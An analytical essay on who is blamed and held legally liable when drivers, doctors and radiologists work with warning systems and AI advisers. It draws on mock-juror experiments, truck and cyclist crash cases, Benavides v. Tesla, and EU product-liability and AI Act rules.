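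The officials and managers who made such choices had far more time than the people who acted on the alert. By October 2025 the school system had nearly two years of alerts to learn from, almost none of which had needed police. Someone could have opened a cancelled alert on a phone and checked whether the cancellation was visible. The officials and managers had at least as much control over that check as the principal had over reading one more message, and they did not have to make it while worrying that a student had a gun.

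## Whom people blame after an accident

Relatives, newspaper readers and jurors often judge a driver without knowing what the driver could see, how often the warning light was right or how much time the driver had. Psychologists recreate this situation with vignettes, which are short written stories about an accident. They change one detail, such as whether a warning system was on, and compare how readers of each version assign responsibility.

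### A driver with an AI assistant

In *Intelligence brings responsibility*, Longin, Bahrami and Deroy (2023) used a story similar to the case of the truck and its warning light. A driver reaches a junction in poor visibility while another car, which has priority, approaches from the right. The driver's car has an AI assistant that gives advice by voice or by vibrating the steering wheel. The assistant is on in some versions and off in others, and the driver either crashes or avoids a crash. Each of 746 people read one version and rated the driver and the assistant on a scale from −100 to 100.

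| Responsibility ratings | After a crash | After an avoided crash |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the driver's rating when the assistant was on | −28 | −43 |
| Change in the assistant's rating when it was on | +47 | +137 |
| Gap with the assistant off | Driver 143 higher | Driver 165 higher |
| Gap with the assistant on | Driver 68 higher | Assistant 14 higher |

Longin and colleagues treat the last difference as a tie. After a crash, people still held the driver mainly responsible, but less so if the assistant had been working. The assistant's responsibility rating rose much more than the driver's fell, so the ratings are not shares of a fixed total.

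Voice and vibration produced the same ratings, although a voice might be expected to make the assistant seem more like a person. Participants also described the assistant as a tool. The pattern was the same when they were asked about blame and praise, which suggests that they did not call the assistant responsible merely as a cause, the way Hart's sea captain blamed the winter storms.

People even seem to think that machines deserve some punishment. In *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems*, Lima, Cha and colleagues (2021) asked 3,315 Americans about harm done by an AI program, a robot or a human. On a scale that apparently ran from 0 to 3, the average rating for deserving punishment was 1.42 for the machines and 2.41 for humans. Yet people thought the machines were hardly aware of what they had done (0.54) and did not expect punishment to deter the machines.

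Outcome bias is the tendency to judge a decision by how things turned out. Longin and colleagues see it in the ratings of the working assistant, which were 86 points higher after an avoided crash than after a crash, while the driver's ratings hardly differed. They suggest that people may demand more evidence of agency before blaming a machine for harm, or may credit advisers with more control over good results than over bad ones.

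A simpler explanation is that, if the assistant gave a correct warning in both stories, it deserved more credit than blame, because it helped to prevent one crash and did nothing to cause the other. The 47-point rise after a crash is harder to explain. Participants may have thought the assistant should have warned the driver earlier or more clearly.

### The same device without AI

In a follow-up, 194 other people read the crash story with a warning device that did not use AI. Longin and colleagues found no significant change in either rating when the device was on, and concluded that people divide responsibility between driver and device only when AI is involved.

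This conclusion is doubtful for the driver, whose rating fell by 17 points when the device was on. The fall is not significant in the statistical model (p = 0.156), but the paper's separate confidence interval for it runs from 6 to 29 points, which excludes zero. The device's rating also fell, by 14 points.

Longin and colleagues analysed the two studies separately and report no test of the difference between them. A significant result in one study and a non-significant result in another do not show that the two effects differ. We can make a rough comparison from the published confidence intervals, treating the samples as independent:

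| Effect of switching the device on, after a crash | With AI | Without AI | Difference (approximate 95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver's rating | −28 | −17 | −11 (−27 to 5) |
| Device's rating | +47 | −14 | +61 (44 to 78) |

People clearly held the AI device more responsible than the ordinary one. But the results do not show that the AI device reduced the driver's responsibility more than the ordinary one did. The researchers recruited the two groups separately instead of randomly assigning people to a device, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

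### Too late to take over

Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022), in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, studied a driver who has even less chance to react. A car has been driving itself without trouble for a long time when it reaches a situation it cannot handle and signals the driver, Robyn, to take over immediately. Robyn fails to, and the car crashes. The request to take over is in effect a collision warning that comes too late.

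The researchers gave each of 250 people one of five versions, in which Robyn was paying full attention, looking for a podcast, thinking about dinner, reading the news or daydreaming about a holiday. Participants recognised that a distracted Robyn was less aware of the road and less able to take over, but they held Robyn almost equally responsible. The researchers estimated that rating Robyn's ability 30 points lower on a 100-point scale would reduce the responsibility rating by only about 2 points. Participants rated the car's responsibility about 65 points below Robyn's, and the manufacturer's about 56 points below Robyn's.

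Beckers and colleagues argue that responsibility should match the driver's ability to control the car, so they consider these judgements unreasonable. Participants' explanations suggest that many applied a different principle. They wrote that Robyn had chosen to use such a car, should have known that it could fail and had a duty to supervise it. This reasoning resembles the philosophers' tracing argument, which bases blame on an earlier choice.

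That is a good reason to blame a driver who was reading the news, a weaker reason to blame one whose mind wandered, and no reason to blame one who paid full attention but had too little time. Participants held Robyn less responsible when attentive than when distracted, but apparently still more responsible than the car or its manufacturer. They also did not clearly distinguish between distractions Robyn chose and those Robyn didn't.

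Few participants mentioned human limits such as slow reactions, and those who did held Robyn less responsible. About four in five participants had rarely or never driven a partly automated car. More experience, or an explanation of how hard it is to supervise a machine, might change their judgement, but the study did not test either.

### Users and onlookers

People who judge the user of a warning system usually don't know how it feels to depend on one. In *Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility in Interactions With Automation*, Douer and Meyer (2022) repeated their quality-inspection task with 30 pairs of students to test whether this affects judgments of responsibility. One student in each pair classified the rectangles with help from a red or green signal, while the other sat behind and saw every rectangle, signal, answer and result.

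| | Poor system | Good system |
|---|---|---|
| User's measured share of the decision | 81% | 49% |
| User's rating of their own contribution (1–7) | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| Onlooker's rating of the user's contribution (1–7) | 4.2 | 3.1 |

Both groups recognised that users contributed less with the good system, but onlookers saw a smaller difference. When asked which system the user had relied on more, users strongly favoured the good one, while onlookers favoured it only slightly. Douer and Meyer warn that managers may therefore blame employees for mistakes they made while rightly trusting a good system. In their earlier study of a factory control room, managers held operators more responsible for bad outcomes than the operators' actual influence justified.

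This fits the fundamental attribution error, the tendency to explain other people's behaviour by their character and neglect their circumstances. But the student experiment is only weak evidence for it, because onlookers did not give higher ratings overall and the questions were about contribution rather than blame. As in the earlier experiments, users also overruled the good system too often, so the onlookers may have been right to attribute more of those decisions to the user.

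Users rated their own ability above the poor system's, although the two were equally good. Onlookers rated the poor system's ability at 5.0 out of 7 if they saw it first, but at 3.6 if they had already seen the good one. A juror who hears about only one accident and one warning system has no such comparison, and may think too highly of the system and too poorly of a driver who distrusted it.

How responsible people feel may not depend much on whether their partner is a machine. Kirchkamp and Strobel (2019) had people make joint decisions about money with either another person or a machine, and found no difference in how responsible or guilty the participants felt.

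### Predicting the judgement

Tsirtsis, Gomez-Rodriguez and Gerstenberg try to predict people's ratings with a formula in *Towards a computational model of responsibility judgments in sequential human-AI collaboration*. They showed 50 people 16 simulated car journeys in which Jane and an AI share the driving. Jane knows which roads are closed, and the AI has information about traffic jams. During the journey, the AI prompts Jane to choose who drives the rest of the way. Jane and the AI arrive too late every time, and participants rated how responsible each was on a scale from 0 to 100.

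The formula for Jane's responsibility is

r = a + b × E + c × S + d × E × S

S is the probability that they would have arrived on time if Jane had made the other choice. E is how likely Jane was to make that other choice, given what she knew. A computer estimates both by simulating each journey many times. The researchers then choose a, b, c and d to fit the ratings. The model accounts for both whether Jane could have prevented the late arrival and what she could have known.

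One model's predictions had a correlation of 0.83 with the average ratings of Jane, who shared the driving with an AI, compared with 0.38 for a simpler model based only on how long she drove. For the AI, the simpler model had a correlation of 0.96, compared with 0.64 for a model that considered what would have happened without the AI's help. People seem to have judged Jane mainly by her choice, and the AI mainly by how much of the driving it did.

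The 0.83 makes the model look somewhat better than it is because the researchers fitted four numbers to only 16 journeys, although the model also did best when they tested it on ratings left out of the fitting. The model describes average ratings better than those of individuals. Time at the wheel was the best predictor for 21 of the 50 participants, and the full model was the best for only three.

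Some journeys also came in pairs to test the effect of hindsight. The two journeys in a pair differed only in whether a traffic jam, which Jane could not have known about, would have made the other choice fail too. Participants held Jane about 6 points more responsible when the other choice would have worked, but the 95% interval runs from −1 to 14, so the jam may have made no difference to their judgments.

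### Doctors who reject an AI's advice

In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked 2,000 American adults to judge, as jurors would, a doctor in a story about a woman with ovarian cancer. The hospital's AI recommends either the standard dose of a drug or one five times as high. The doctor accepts the advice or gives the other dose, and the treatment harms the patient in every version. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable doctor could have made that decision.

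Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with American adults, German adults and German physicians. They included physicians because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts, while American juries decide between experts hired by each side.

| Average rating of the doctor's decision | Standard dose, as AI advised | Non-standard dose, as AI advised | Standard dose, against AI advice | Non-standard dose, against AI advice |
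|---|---|---|---|---|
| US adults, 2020 | 5.77 | 5.09 | 4.55 | 3.87 |
| US adults, 2023 | 5.45 | 5.16 | 5.03 | 4.74 |
| German adults | 5.24 | 4.80 | 4.94 | 4.73 |
| German physicians | 6.03 | 6.07 | 5.79 | 5.31 |

(Tacconelli and colleagues print the German physicians' second figure as 60.07, evidently a misprint.)

All four groups gave their lowest rating to the doctor who followed neither the AI's advice nor standard care. In the first experiment, following the AI raised the rating by 1.22 points, whether the dose was standard or unusual, and giving the standard dose raised it by 0.68. A doctor who followed the AI's advice and gave an unusual, harmful dose was therefore rated slightly higher than one who rejected the advice and gave the standard dose.

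The pattern of the American results replicated, as Tacconelli and colleagues stress, but following the AI raised the rating by only 0.42 points in the replication, about a third as much as before. Public attitudes to AI may have changed, or the two samples may have differed in other ways. For German adults, standard care mattered more than the AI's advice.

### A brain bleed the AI had flagged

The cancer experiments concern advice about treatment. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes a case more like the truck's warning light. Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked more than 1,300 people to act as jurors in lawsuits against radiologists. In one case, a radiologist overlooks bleeding in a stroke patient's brain. The radiologist makes the same mistake in every version of the case, but the AI's result varies.

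| What the jurors learned about the AI | Share siding with the patient |
|---|---|
| Nothing (no AI in the story) | Just over 56% |
| It also missed the bleeding | 50% |
| It also missed the bleeding, and jurors saw how often it misses | About 33% |
| It correctly flagged the bleeding | Nearly 75% |

The radiologist's defence suffered much more when the AI gave a correct warning than it gained when the AI also missed the problem. If people judge truck drivers the same way, they will blame a driver who turns despite a correct warning more than one whose truck had no warning system, and they will blame a driver only somewhat less if the system also missed the cyclist.

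AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports that telling jurors the AI's error rates helped radiologists and reduced the penalty for disagreeing with the AI. The researchers told some jurors that half of the AI's flags were false, and others that 1% of the scans it cleared were abnormal. In the terms used for the truck, these are a positive predictive value of 50% and a negative predictive value of 99%.

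Bernstein suggests that people tend to think AI is "magic" and become more sympathetic to radiologists once they learn that it makes mistakes. This explanation makes sense for the 50% figure but less for the 1% figure, which indicates a very good system. Jurors who saw the 1% figure may have reasoned that a radiologist had good reason to agree with an AI that is right 99% of the time, or that a bleed both had missed must have been hard to see.

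Blame also depends on how the radiologist works with the AI. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* reports a later experiment with 282 people acting as jurors, in which the AI always flagged the bleeding and the radiologist always missed it. When the radiologist read the scan only once, after seeing the AI's result, 106 of 142 jurors (75%) sided with the patient, compared with 74 of 140 (53%) when the radiologist read it both before and after seeing the result.

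The second radiologist examined the images twice and also formed an opinion independently of the AI, so the experiment cannot show which of these impressed the jurors. A hospital can record a radiologist's first reading, but a truck driver who checks the mirrors before the warning light comes on would find it harder to prove having done so, because a glance usually leaves no record.

Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, warns in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* that fear of blame discourages radiologists from disagreeing with AI. Patients may then undergo unnecessary tests, which bring worry and expense.

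### Where the findings conflict

In all the studies, people still held the human responsible when a machine was involved, but the findings differ on whether the machine increased or reduced the blame. People rated the driver in the junction story less responsible for a crash if the assistant was on, but they judged the radiologist in the brain-bleed story more harshly if the AI had flagged the bleeding.

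The questions may be part of the explanation. Longin and colleagues let people rate the assistant as well as the driver, but the mock jurors had to choose between a patient and a radiologist and could not assign responsibility to the AI. The radiologist also had a specific, correct warning and rejected it after examining the scan, while the driver had to act quickly in poor visibility.

Researchers also disagree about whether people are harder on machines or on humans. *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming* cites one study in which people held an automated car less responsible than a human driver for an equally serious crash, and another in which they judged the automated crash more harshly. *Who's to Blame?*, by Meier, Wylie and Laham, may reconcile these findings. In three studies with 628 people, blame depended on who had violated a norm,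 regardless of whether the violator was human or machine. When people blamed one party more, they blamed the other less.

This would explain many of the other results. Participants blamed Robyn for failing to supervise the car, and a radiologist who dismisses a correct flag may seem more careless than one who agrees with the AI. But it doesn't explain why people held a working assistant more responsible than one that was switched off, unless they thought the working one had broken a norm too.

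### From a written case to a verdict

Mock jurors read about a page and answer alone, whereas real jurors hear experts from both sides, watch the witnesses and discuss the case with each other. Tobia and colleagues note that their experiment included no expert testimony and that only a fraction of malpractice cases reach a jury. The results may still matter for cases that settle, because lawyers negotiate with a likely verdict in mind.

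Discussion among jurors could make the differences between conditions larger or smaller. If we drew juries of twelve at random from the people in the double-reading experiment, then before any discussion a majority would side with the patient in about 94% of juries when the radiologist had read the scan once, and in about 47% when the radiologist had read it twice. The share of individuals who sided with the patient differed by only 22 percentage points. If initial majorities usually prevailed, the number of readings would matter more in court than in the experiment, but a persuasive expert could reverse either result.

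Hindsight may also be stronger in court, where jurors can see the evidence, than among people who only read a written story. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes Leonard Berlin's observation that once someone has pointed out an abnormality and jurors can see it themselves, it is hard to persuade them to excuse a trained radiologist for missing it. The same could happen in truck cases if jurors are told where to look and then watch a video in which the cyclist is plainly visible.

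Online samples also differ from juries. Tobia and colleagues excluded about a third of the people who completed their survey, mostly for failing comprehension checks, although their results held with everyone included. In the first part of the junction study, 68% of participants had a degree. Every scenario in the juror experiments ended in harm, so the experiments cannot measure outcome bias. To measure it, researchers would have to show people the same decision with a good and a bad outcome.

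AJMC (2026) adds that nobody knows whether reading a scan twice protects a radiologist when the AI misses the abnormality too. For the truck, the most useful experiment not yet done would be about a driver who ignores a true alarm after hundreds of false ones. The radiology results suggest that jurors would be more lenient if they heard about the false alarms, though perhaps less lenient than with a radiologist, because a driver only has to wait.

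## Who is liable in law

A cyclist injured by a turning truck can often claim compensation from several parties, including the driver, the driver's employer, the truck's manufacturer and the company that made or fitted the warning system. The state may also prosecute the driver. One court can acquit the driver while another orders the employer to pay, because a criminal conviction requires stronger proof. A coroner investigates how someone died but does not decide criminal guilt or liability for compensation.

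Court decisions about cyclist warning lights in trucks are hard to find, probably because few trucks had them until recently. But courts have often judged drivers who could not see the cyclist they hit, and coroners have investigated deaths in which other warning devices failed or made no difference.

### The driver

Drivers owe other road users a duty of reasonable care. Two New Zealand cases about cyclists in a truck's blind spot ended differently because the drivers dealt with the blind spot differently.

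In 2016, a judge in Christchurch convicted a truck driver of careless driving causing death. The NZ Herald reports that the driver knew about the truck's blind spots and did not know whether anyone was in the cycle lane, but took no precautions. According to Court News' *Truckie found guilty in cycle death case* (2016), the judge found that the cyclist would have come into view if the driver had waited "for even a couple of seconds". In another case, a judge in Tauranga acquitted a driver who, Newstalk ZB reports, had indicated for 12 seconds and checked the mirrors.

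If the Christchurch truck had been fitted with a warning light that stayed off, the driver could have argued that relying on the light was a precaution. That argument would be strongest if the light were reliable and covered exactly the area the mirrors missed, but it is weak when a two-second wait would have revealed the cyclist. For the Tauranga driver, an unlit warning light would have been further evidence of care, but the mirror checks and the indicator were enough to show care without it.

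A driver may be criminally liable for killing a cyclist they could not have seen. *Urteil* (2014), a German news report, describes a truck driver who killed a cyclist while turning right. Prosecutors dropped the case after an expert concluded that the driver could not have seen the bicycle. The cyclist's widow challenged this, and the appeal court in Hamm held that a driver can be guilty of negligent homicide for failing to keep to walking pace in such a turn. On this reasoning, poor visibility is a reason to slow down even when the truck has a warning light, because the light might miss someone.

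A device can also give the driver one more thing to check. *Auf Parkplätzen ist besondere Vorsicht geboten* (2022) describes a Munich case in which a driver reversed out of a parking space into another car without looking behind or at the reversing camera. Either check would have revealed the other car. The same reasoning should apply to a warning light, although a camera only displays a picture and leaves the driver to spot the hazard. A careful driver would check both the light and the mirrors, so a driver who neglects either can be at fault.

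Broken equipment may reduce a driver's blame without removing it. Transporting New Zealand describes a fatal crash in which the side indicators on a truck's cab did not work. The investigator counted this as a contributing factor, along with the road layout, the driver's use of a phone for directions and the cyclist's failure to notice the rear indicator. But he or she named the driver's failure to detect the cyclist as the cause, and the driver was sentenced for careless driving causing death.

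### The employer

In most legal systems, an employer must compensate people whom an employee negligently injures while working, even if the employer did nothing wrong. German law also makes a vehicle's keeper liable for most injuries the vehicle causes, even if nobody was at fault. An injured cyclist's right to compensation may therefore not depend on whether the warning light came on.

An employer can also be negligent itself, for instance by failing to repair a warning system. A Belfast inquest examined the death of a cyclist hit by a lorry that was turning left. The lorry was meant to play a spoken warning to people outside when it turned. Stickybottle's *Lorry that struck cyclist, killing him, had faulty warning system, blind spot* reports that the message was "very faint and barely audible" when investigators tested it, and that the driver had not known about the fault. According to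 road.cc, power-washing may have damaged the speaker.

The coroner found that the driver had made the appropriate checks. The cyclist had crossed while the pedestrian light was red and was probably in a blind spot. The faulty speaker therefore doesn't seem to have counted against the driver, though the coroner said that drivers needed to make sure their safety systems worked. A driver in the cab may not be able to hear how loud an outside speaker is, so the firm that washes and inspects the lorry seems better placed to check it.

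A working warning may not prevent a death either. In a 2013 London case, a lorry's indicator was flashing and an outside alarm was announcing a left turn before the lorry killed a cyclist beside it. The coroner recorded a "traumatic road death" and, as road.cc reports, did not wish to blame the cyclist. The Coroner's Office for the County of Dorset's *Sarah Lewis Prevention of future deaths report* (2021) concerns a reversing lorry with warning lights, an alarm and seven mirrors. A pedestrian stepped out behind it, where she was completely hidden, probably while the driver was checking the nearside mirror or the road around the lorry. The coroner reported a risk of further deaths despite this equipment.

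These devices warned people outside the truck. A safety bulletin from the building-materials company Cemex UK describes a failure more like that of the cyclist light. A truck hit a cyclist after a design fault had disabled its proximity sensors and right-turn alarms. The driver had seen the cyclist while waiting at a red light but could not see him during the turn. The bulletin mentions checks before each shift and a procedure for parking trucks with critical safety faults. If a firm knows such sensors are broken and sends the truck out anyway, the driver's earlier sight of the cyclist does not excuse the firm. The design fault may also give the firm a claim against the maker.

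### Recorded warnings as evidence

Many simple warning lights keep no record, but fleets often add cameras or data recorders that do. A recording can show that a warning came two seconds before a crash and that the driver did not brake. It can also show that the driver had ignored fifty earlier warnings and that nobody at the firm had asked why.

The second kind of evidence is dangerous for an employer. In an interview with Heavy Duty Trucking (2010), Stanfield described seeing lawyers use logged data against trucking companies that had not reviewed it before an accident. Frequent hard braking, for example, suggests that a driver follows other vehicles too closely. If the company had this information and did nothing, a claimant can argue that the company should have prevented the crash. Arnold & Itkin, a law firm that represents injured people, also treats switched-off systems and dirty sensors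 as possible negligence by the trucking company.

A large number of warnings is a poor excuse for a firm never to review any. With the loose threshold in the earlier example, a driver gets 518 warnings in a working year, so a firm with 100 trucks would record about 52,000. Spending one minute on each would take about 860 hours, or roughly half of one employee's working year. With the strict threshold, it would take 110 hours. Reviewing only a sample would take much less time.

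Records can also protect a firm, so deliberately keeping none would be risky. Fleet Maintenance's *Nuclear verdict disarmament* points out that a video may show that the truck driver was not at fault.

In many American states, once an employer admits that the driver was its employee, a procedural rule prevents claimants from using evidence about its hiring, training or supervision, according to Heavy Duty Trucking. The reasoning is that the employer must pay for the driver's negligence anyway. But if the employer ignored a year of warnings before a crash, the jury may never learn of them, which would make the driver look more to blame.

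Some evidence doesn't exist. After investigating two crashes involving Ford's partial automation, the US National Transportation Safety Board found that no federal rule required carmakers to record data about such systems. The available information was inconsistent, and local police and safety investigators often could not get it.

### The manufacturer, the installer and the manual

A manufacturer may be liable for designing a system badly or for failing to tell users about the system's limits. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which business groups filed in support of the carmaker Tesla, describes two tests that Florida courts use for a defect. One is whether the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when used as intended or in a foreseeable way. The other is whether a reasonable alternative design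 would have reduced the foreseeable risk and the product was not reasonably safe without it. The courts must judge the design by what was known when the company made the product.

The second test could matter for a truck system that mistakes signposts for cyclists. A claimant could cite the best system in the Swiss comparison, which gave no false warnings in real traffic, as evidence that a better design was feasible, at least for systems made later.

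Claims that a truck should have had a warning system are harder to win. In December 2025 a Connecticut jury cleared Daimler's American truck company over a 2016 Freightliner that had no sound or vibration alerts for obstacles ahead. According to the legal news site Exlitem, the company argued that the truck met all the safety standards of its time. Land Line's *Navistar settles crash lawsuit blaming lack of optional safety features* describes a similar claim about a truck without a collision warning or automatic braking, neither of which federal law required. Navistar settled, so no court decided whether leaving them out was negligent.

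A company that adds a system to an existing truck can be liable for fitting it badly, for example by aiming the sensor too high. The system's maker will then blame the installer, who may blame the instructions. This is one reason to test each truck with a dummy bicycle after installation and record the result.

Manufacturers often use their manuals to try to leave responsibility with the driver. *OnSide Warnings, Cautions and Operating Guidelines*, for a truck blind-spot system, instructs drivers never to rely solely on the system and to take "corrective measures" themselves when it warns them. The system does not warn about bicycles or pedestrians and gives no alerts below 15 mph (24 km/h). Most right turns are made below that speed, so the absence of an alert during one does not mean the blind spot is clear.

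Such a notice makes it hard for a driver to claim that they expected the system to detect cyclists, or for a haulage firm to present the system as protection for cyclists in city traffic. But the cyclist never agreed to the notice, so it cannot take away their right to compensation. It also doesn't excuse an unsafe design if the maker could reasonably have chosen a safer one.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's brief cites a news article on why warning labels may be pointless. If people ignore labels, that is an argument against making companies add more, but it also weakens a company's defence that it warned users in the manual.

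### Dividing the damages

Under comparative fault, a court divides responsibility among everyone who contributed to the harm, including the injured person. Suppose a cyclist's losses are €600,000, and a court finds the driver 60% at fault, the maker of a defective warning system 25% and the cyclist 15%. The cyclist bears 15% of the loss, or €90,000, and can recover the other €510,000.

In some places each party owes the cyclist only its own share. In others, liability is joint, so the cyclist can collect the whole €510,000 from either party, which must then try to recover the other's share.

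| | Separate shares | Joint liability |
|---|---|---|
| Cyclist can claim from the driver's employer | €360,000 | Up to €510,000 |
| Cyclist can claim from the maker | €150,000 | Up to €510,000 |
| Total if both can pay | €510,000 | €510,000 |
| Total if the driver's side cannot pay | €150,000 | €510,000 |

Courts set these percentages by judgement. The Deutscher Anwaltverein, the German lawyers' association, reports that after a van and a car collided while both were reversing in a car park, a German court made the van driver pay 75% because he should have seen the car. A Munich court cut another claim by 20% because the claimant had parked in a gap that drivers used to reach the next row, according to the Bayerischer Verfassungsgerichtshof (2026). A driver whose causal share is 0.42 by Douer and Meyer's formula could owe all of the damages or none, because courts also consider what the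 driver ought to have done.

If a car's warning light was on and the driver turned anyway, a court would probably assign most or all of the fault to the driver. If a defect kept the light off, the manufacturer's share should be larger, especially if the driver had looked properly. In some American states, a claimant who was mostly at fault receives nothing, so a small change in the percentage of fault can determine whether the claimant is compensated at all.

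### *Benavides v. Tesla*: a system that steered

The best-known recent verdict against the maker of a driver-assistance system concerns Tesla's Autopilot, which steers and controls speed as well as warning the driver. In April 2019, a driver in Key Largo, Florida, went through a junction at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV, killing a 22-year-old woman and severely injuring her boyfriend. The driver was searching for a dropped phone and had overridden Autopilot's speed control by pressing the accelerator.

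The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida (2025) lists four claims against Tesla: defective design, failure to warn, defective manufacture and negligent misrepresentation. Fortune (2025) reports that the judge rejected the manufacture and misrepresentation claims before the trial but let the other two go ahead, along with a claim for punitive damages, which are meant to punish the company.

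In August 2025 the jury held the driver 67% responsible and Tesla 33%, according to the law firm Hanson Bridgett (2025). Exlitem's *Jury Awards $329M in Fatal Florida Crash* (2026) gives the total award as $329 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla has to pay about $243 million, made up of all the punitive damages and 33% of the other $129 million, which is compensation (about $42.6 million). The driver had settled separately with the claimants.

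The claimants argued that the car should have prevented drivers from using Autopilot on unsuitable roads, used a camera to check that they were paying attention, and braked for hazards outside the lane. The first two features are meant to stop people from relying on automation when they shouldn't. Tesla had warned drivers to stay attentive, but WSHB, a law firm that writes from the defence side, reports that the court let the jury weigh those warnings against how Tesla had marketed Autopilot.

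The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and its allies reply in their brief that no car in 2019 could have prevented this crash and that consumers did not expect these features. They also argue that braking for hazards outside the lane would have caused more needless stops. Their best point is that the driver was pressing the accelerator, which makes it harder to blame the crash on his trust in Autopilot. But he may have thought the car would still brake for an obstacle, and a maker can be expected to foresee that mistake.

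A claim about over-reliance would be much harder to make against the maker of a truck's warning light than against the maker of Autopilot. Autopilot takes over part of the driving, so its maker has to plan for drivers who stop paying attention, whereas a driver with a warning light still does all the driving. The claim would be more plausible if the maker had advertised the light as a replacement for checking the mirrors.

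In February 2026 the judge refused to overturn the verdict, saying the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026). Tesla appealed to the federal Eleventh Circuit, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) still listed the case as pending in August 2026.

According to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to reverse the verdict against Tesla or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation. The $200 million in punitive damages is 4.7 times Tesla's share of the compensation but about 1.6 times the full $129 million. A limit of three times Tesla's share would cut the punitive damages to about $128 million, while a limit based on the full compensation would not reduce them.

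### European rules on vehicles and defective products

The EU's General Safety Regulation requires trucks and buses to have systems that detect pedestrians and cyclists close to the front or near side. The systems must either warn the driver or avoid the collision, so a warning alone is enough. The UN rules described earlier supply the technical details, but neither they nor the regulation determines who pays after a crash.

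The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, while the 1985 directive continues to cover older ones. Since trucks stay in use for many years, courts will have to apply both for a long time.

The new directive explicitly treats software as a product, whether it is built into a truck or supplied separately. A manufacturer can therefore be liable for a faulty update, or for failing to supply an update needed for safety, as long as the software remains under its control. A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control can be liable as the product's manufacturer. This could apply to some installers.

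A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider how the maker presented the product and how people could foreseeably use it. If the product's purpose is to prevent damage, they must also consider any failure to prevent it. That description closely fits a cyclist warning light, but failing to detect one cyclist does not automatically make the light defective, because people may not be entitled to expect perfect detection.

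The injured person must still prove the damage, the defect and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence if the claim is plausible, and must presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. It must also presume one if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage. If the technology makes proof excessively difficult, showing that a defect is likely can be enough. The manufacturer can try to rebut each of these presumptions.

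Suppose the light stayed off for a cyclist riding at 15 km/h, 2 metres from the truck, in conditions where the UN rule required a signal. The cyclist could use that failure to establish a presumption that the system was defective. If the cyclist had been behind a row of parked cars, where the rule may not require detection, they would need other evidence of a defect. In either case, type approval would not protect the maker unless the legal requirements themselves had caused the defect.

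If the system is defective, the driver's carelessness does not reduce what the manufacturer owes the cyclist, though the cyclist's own fault can. In the earlier example, the cyclist could claim the full €510,000 from the manufacturer, which could then seek a contribution from the driver's side under national law. In *Benavides*, by contrast, Tesla owed only its 33% share of the compensation. A manufacturer cannot use a contract or disclaimer to exclude its liability to the injured person.

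The directive does not cover careless drivers or employers, who remain subject to national law. The EU had proposed a separate directive on liability for AI but withdrew it in February 2025 (Obidzinski and Oytana, 2025, *Advisory algorithms, automation bias and liability rules*).

### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires providers of AI systems that it classes as high-risk to design them so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their output and overrule or stop them. The Act names automation bias and requires providers to enable overseers to remain aware of it, particularly when a system gives information or recommendations for human decisions. Organisations that use such a system must assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

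Awareness alone may not achieve much, since written cautions had inconsistent effects in the experiments described earlier. The requirement for training and authority seems more useful, provided that overseers also have time to check.

These duties were due to start in August 2026 for sensitive uses such as recruitment and in August 2027 for AI in certain regulated products. The 2026 amendments postponed the first date to 2 December 2027 and the second to 2 August 2028.

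Type-approved vehicles fall almost entirely outside these duties. The AI Act leaves them to the EU's vehicle rules, including the General Safety Regulation, and requires the Commission to take the oversight requirements into account when it writes future vehicle rules on AI safety components. An employer using high-risk software to rank job applicants will have to appoint a competent overseer. A haulage firm whose drivers use a cyclist warning light therefore has no such duty under the Act, and the Act doesn't require it to tell drivers about automation bias. The firm still has its ordinary duties as an employer.

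### Sharing liability between maker and user

Legal rules also affect how carefully companies design systems and people use them. Obidzinski and Oytana use a mathematical model to work out how the maker and the user of an advisory algorithm should share liability for harm to a third party.

In a medical version of the model, an AI predicts whether a patient has a disease. The doctor can make an effort to find out whether treatment would help if the patient has the disease. If the AI predicts the disease, the doctor treats the patient unless the doctor finds that treatment wouldn't help. Treating a patient who doesn't have the disease causes harm.

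The lawmaker first decides what share of the liability the user bears, α, leaving 1 − α for the maker. The maker then chooses the AI's accuracy, q, and its price. Finally, the user decides whether to buy the prediction and how much effort, e, to make. If v is the probability that treatment would help a patient with the disease, and c is the harm from treating someone without it, the expected loss after a positive prediction is

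loss = (1 − q) × (1 − (1 − v) × e) × c

Each further unit of effort reduces the expected loss by (1 − q) × (1 − v) × c, where the first factor is the probability that the prediction is wrong and the second is the probability that the doctor treats the patient anyway. The ideal user adds effort until the burden of the next unit exceeds this reduction.

Here, automation bias means overestimating the AI's accuracy. If the user believes that the accuracy is q̃ instead of q, the perceived benefit of another unit of effort is only α × (1 − q̃) × (1 − v) × c. As an invented example, suppose q is 90%, v is 50%, c is 100, and the cost of the next unit of effort is ten times the effort already made.

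| User | Share of liability | Effort | Wrong positive predictions that lead to treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows that the accuracy is 90% | 100% | 0.5 | 75% |
| Believes that it is 96% | 100% | 0.2 | 90% |
| Believes that it is 96% | 50% | 0.1 | 95% |

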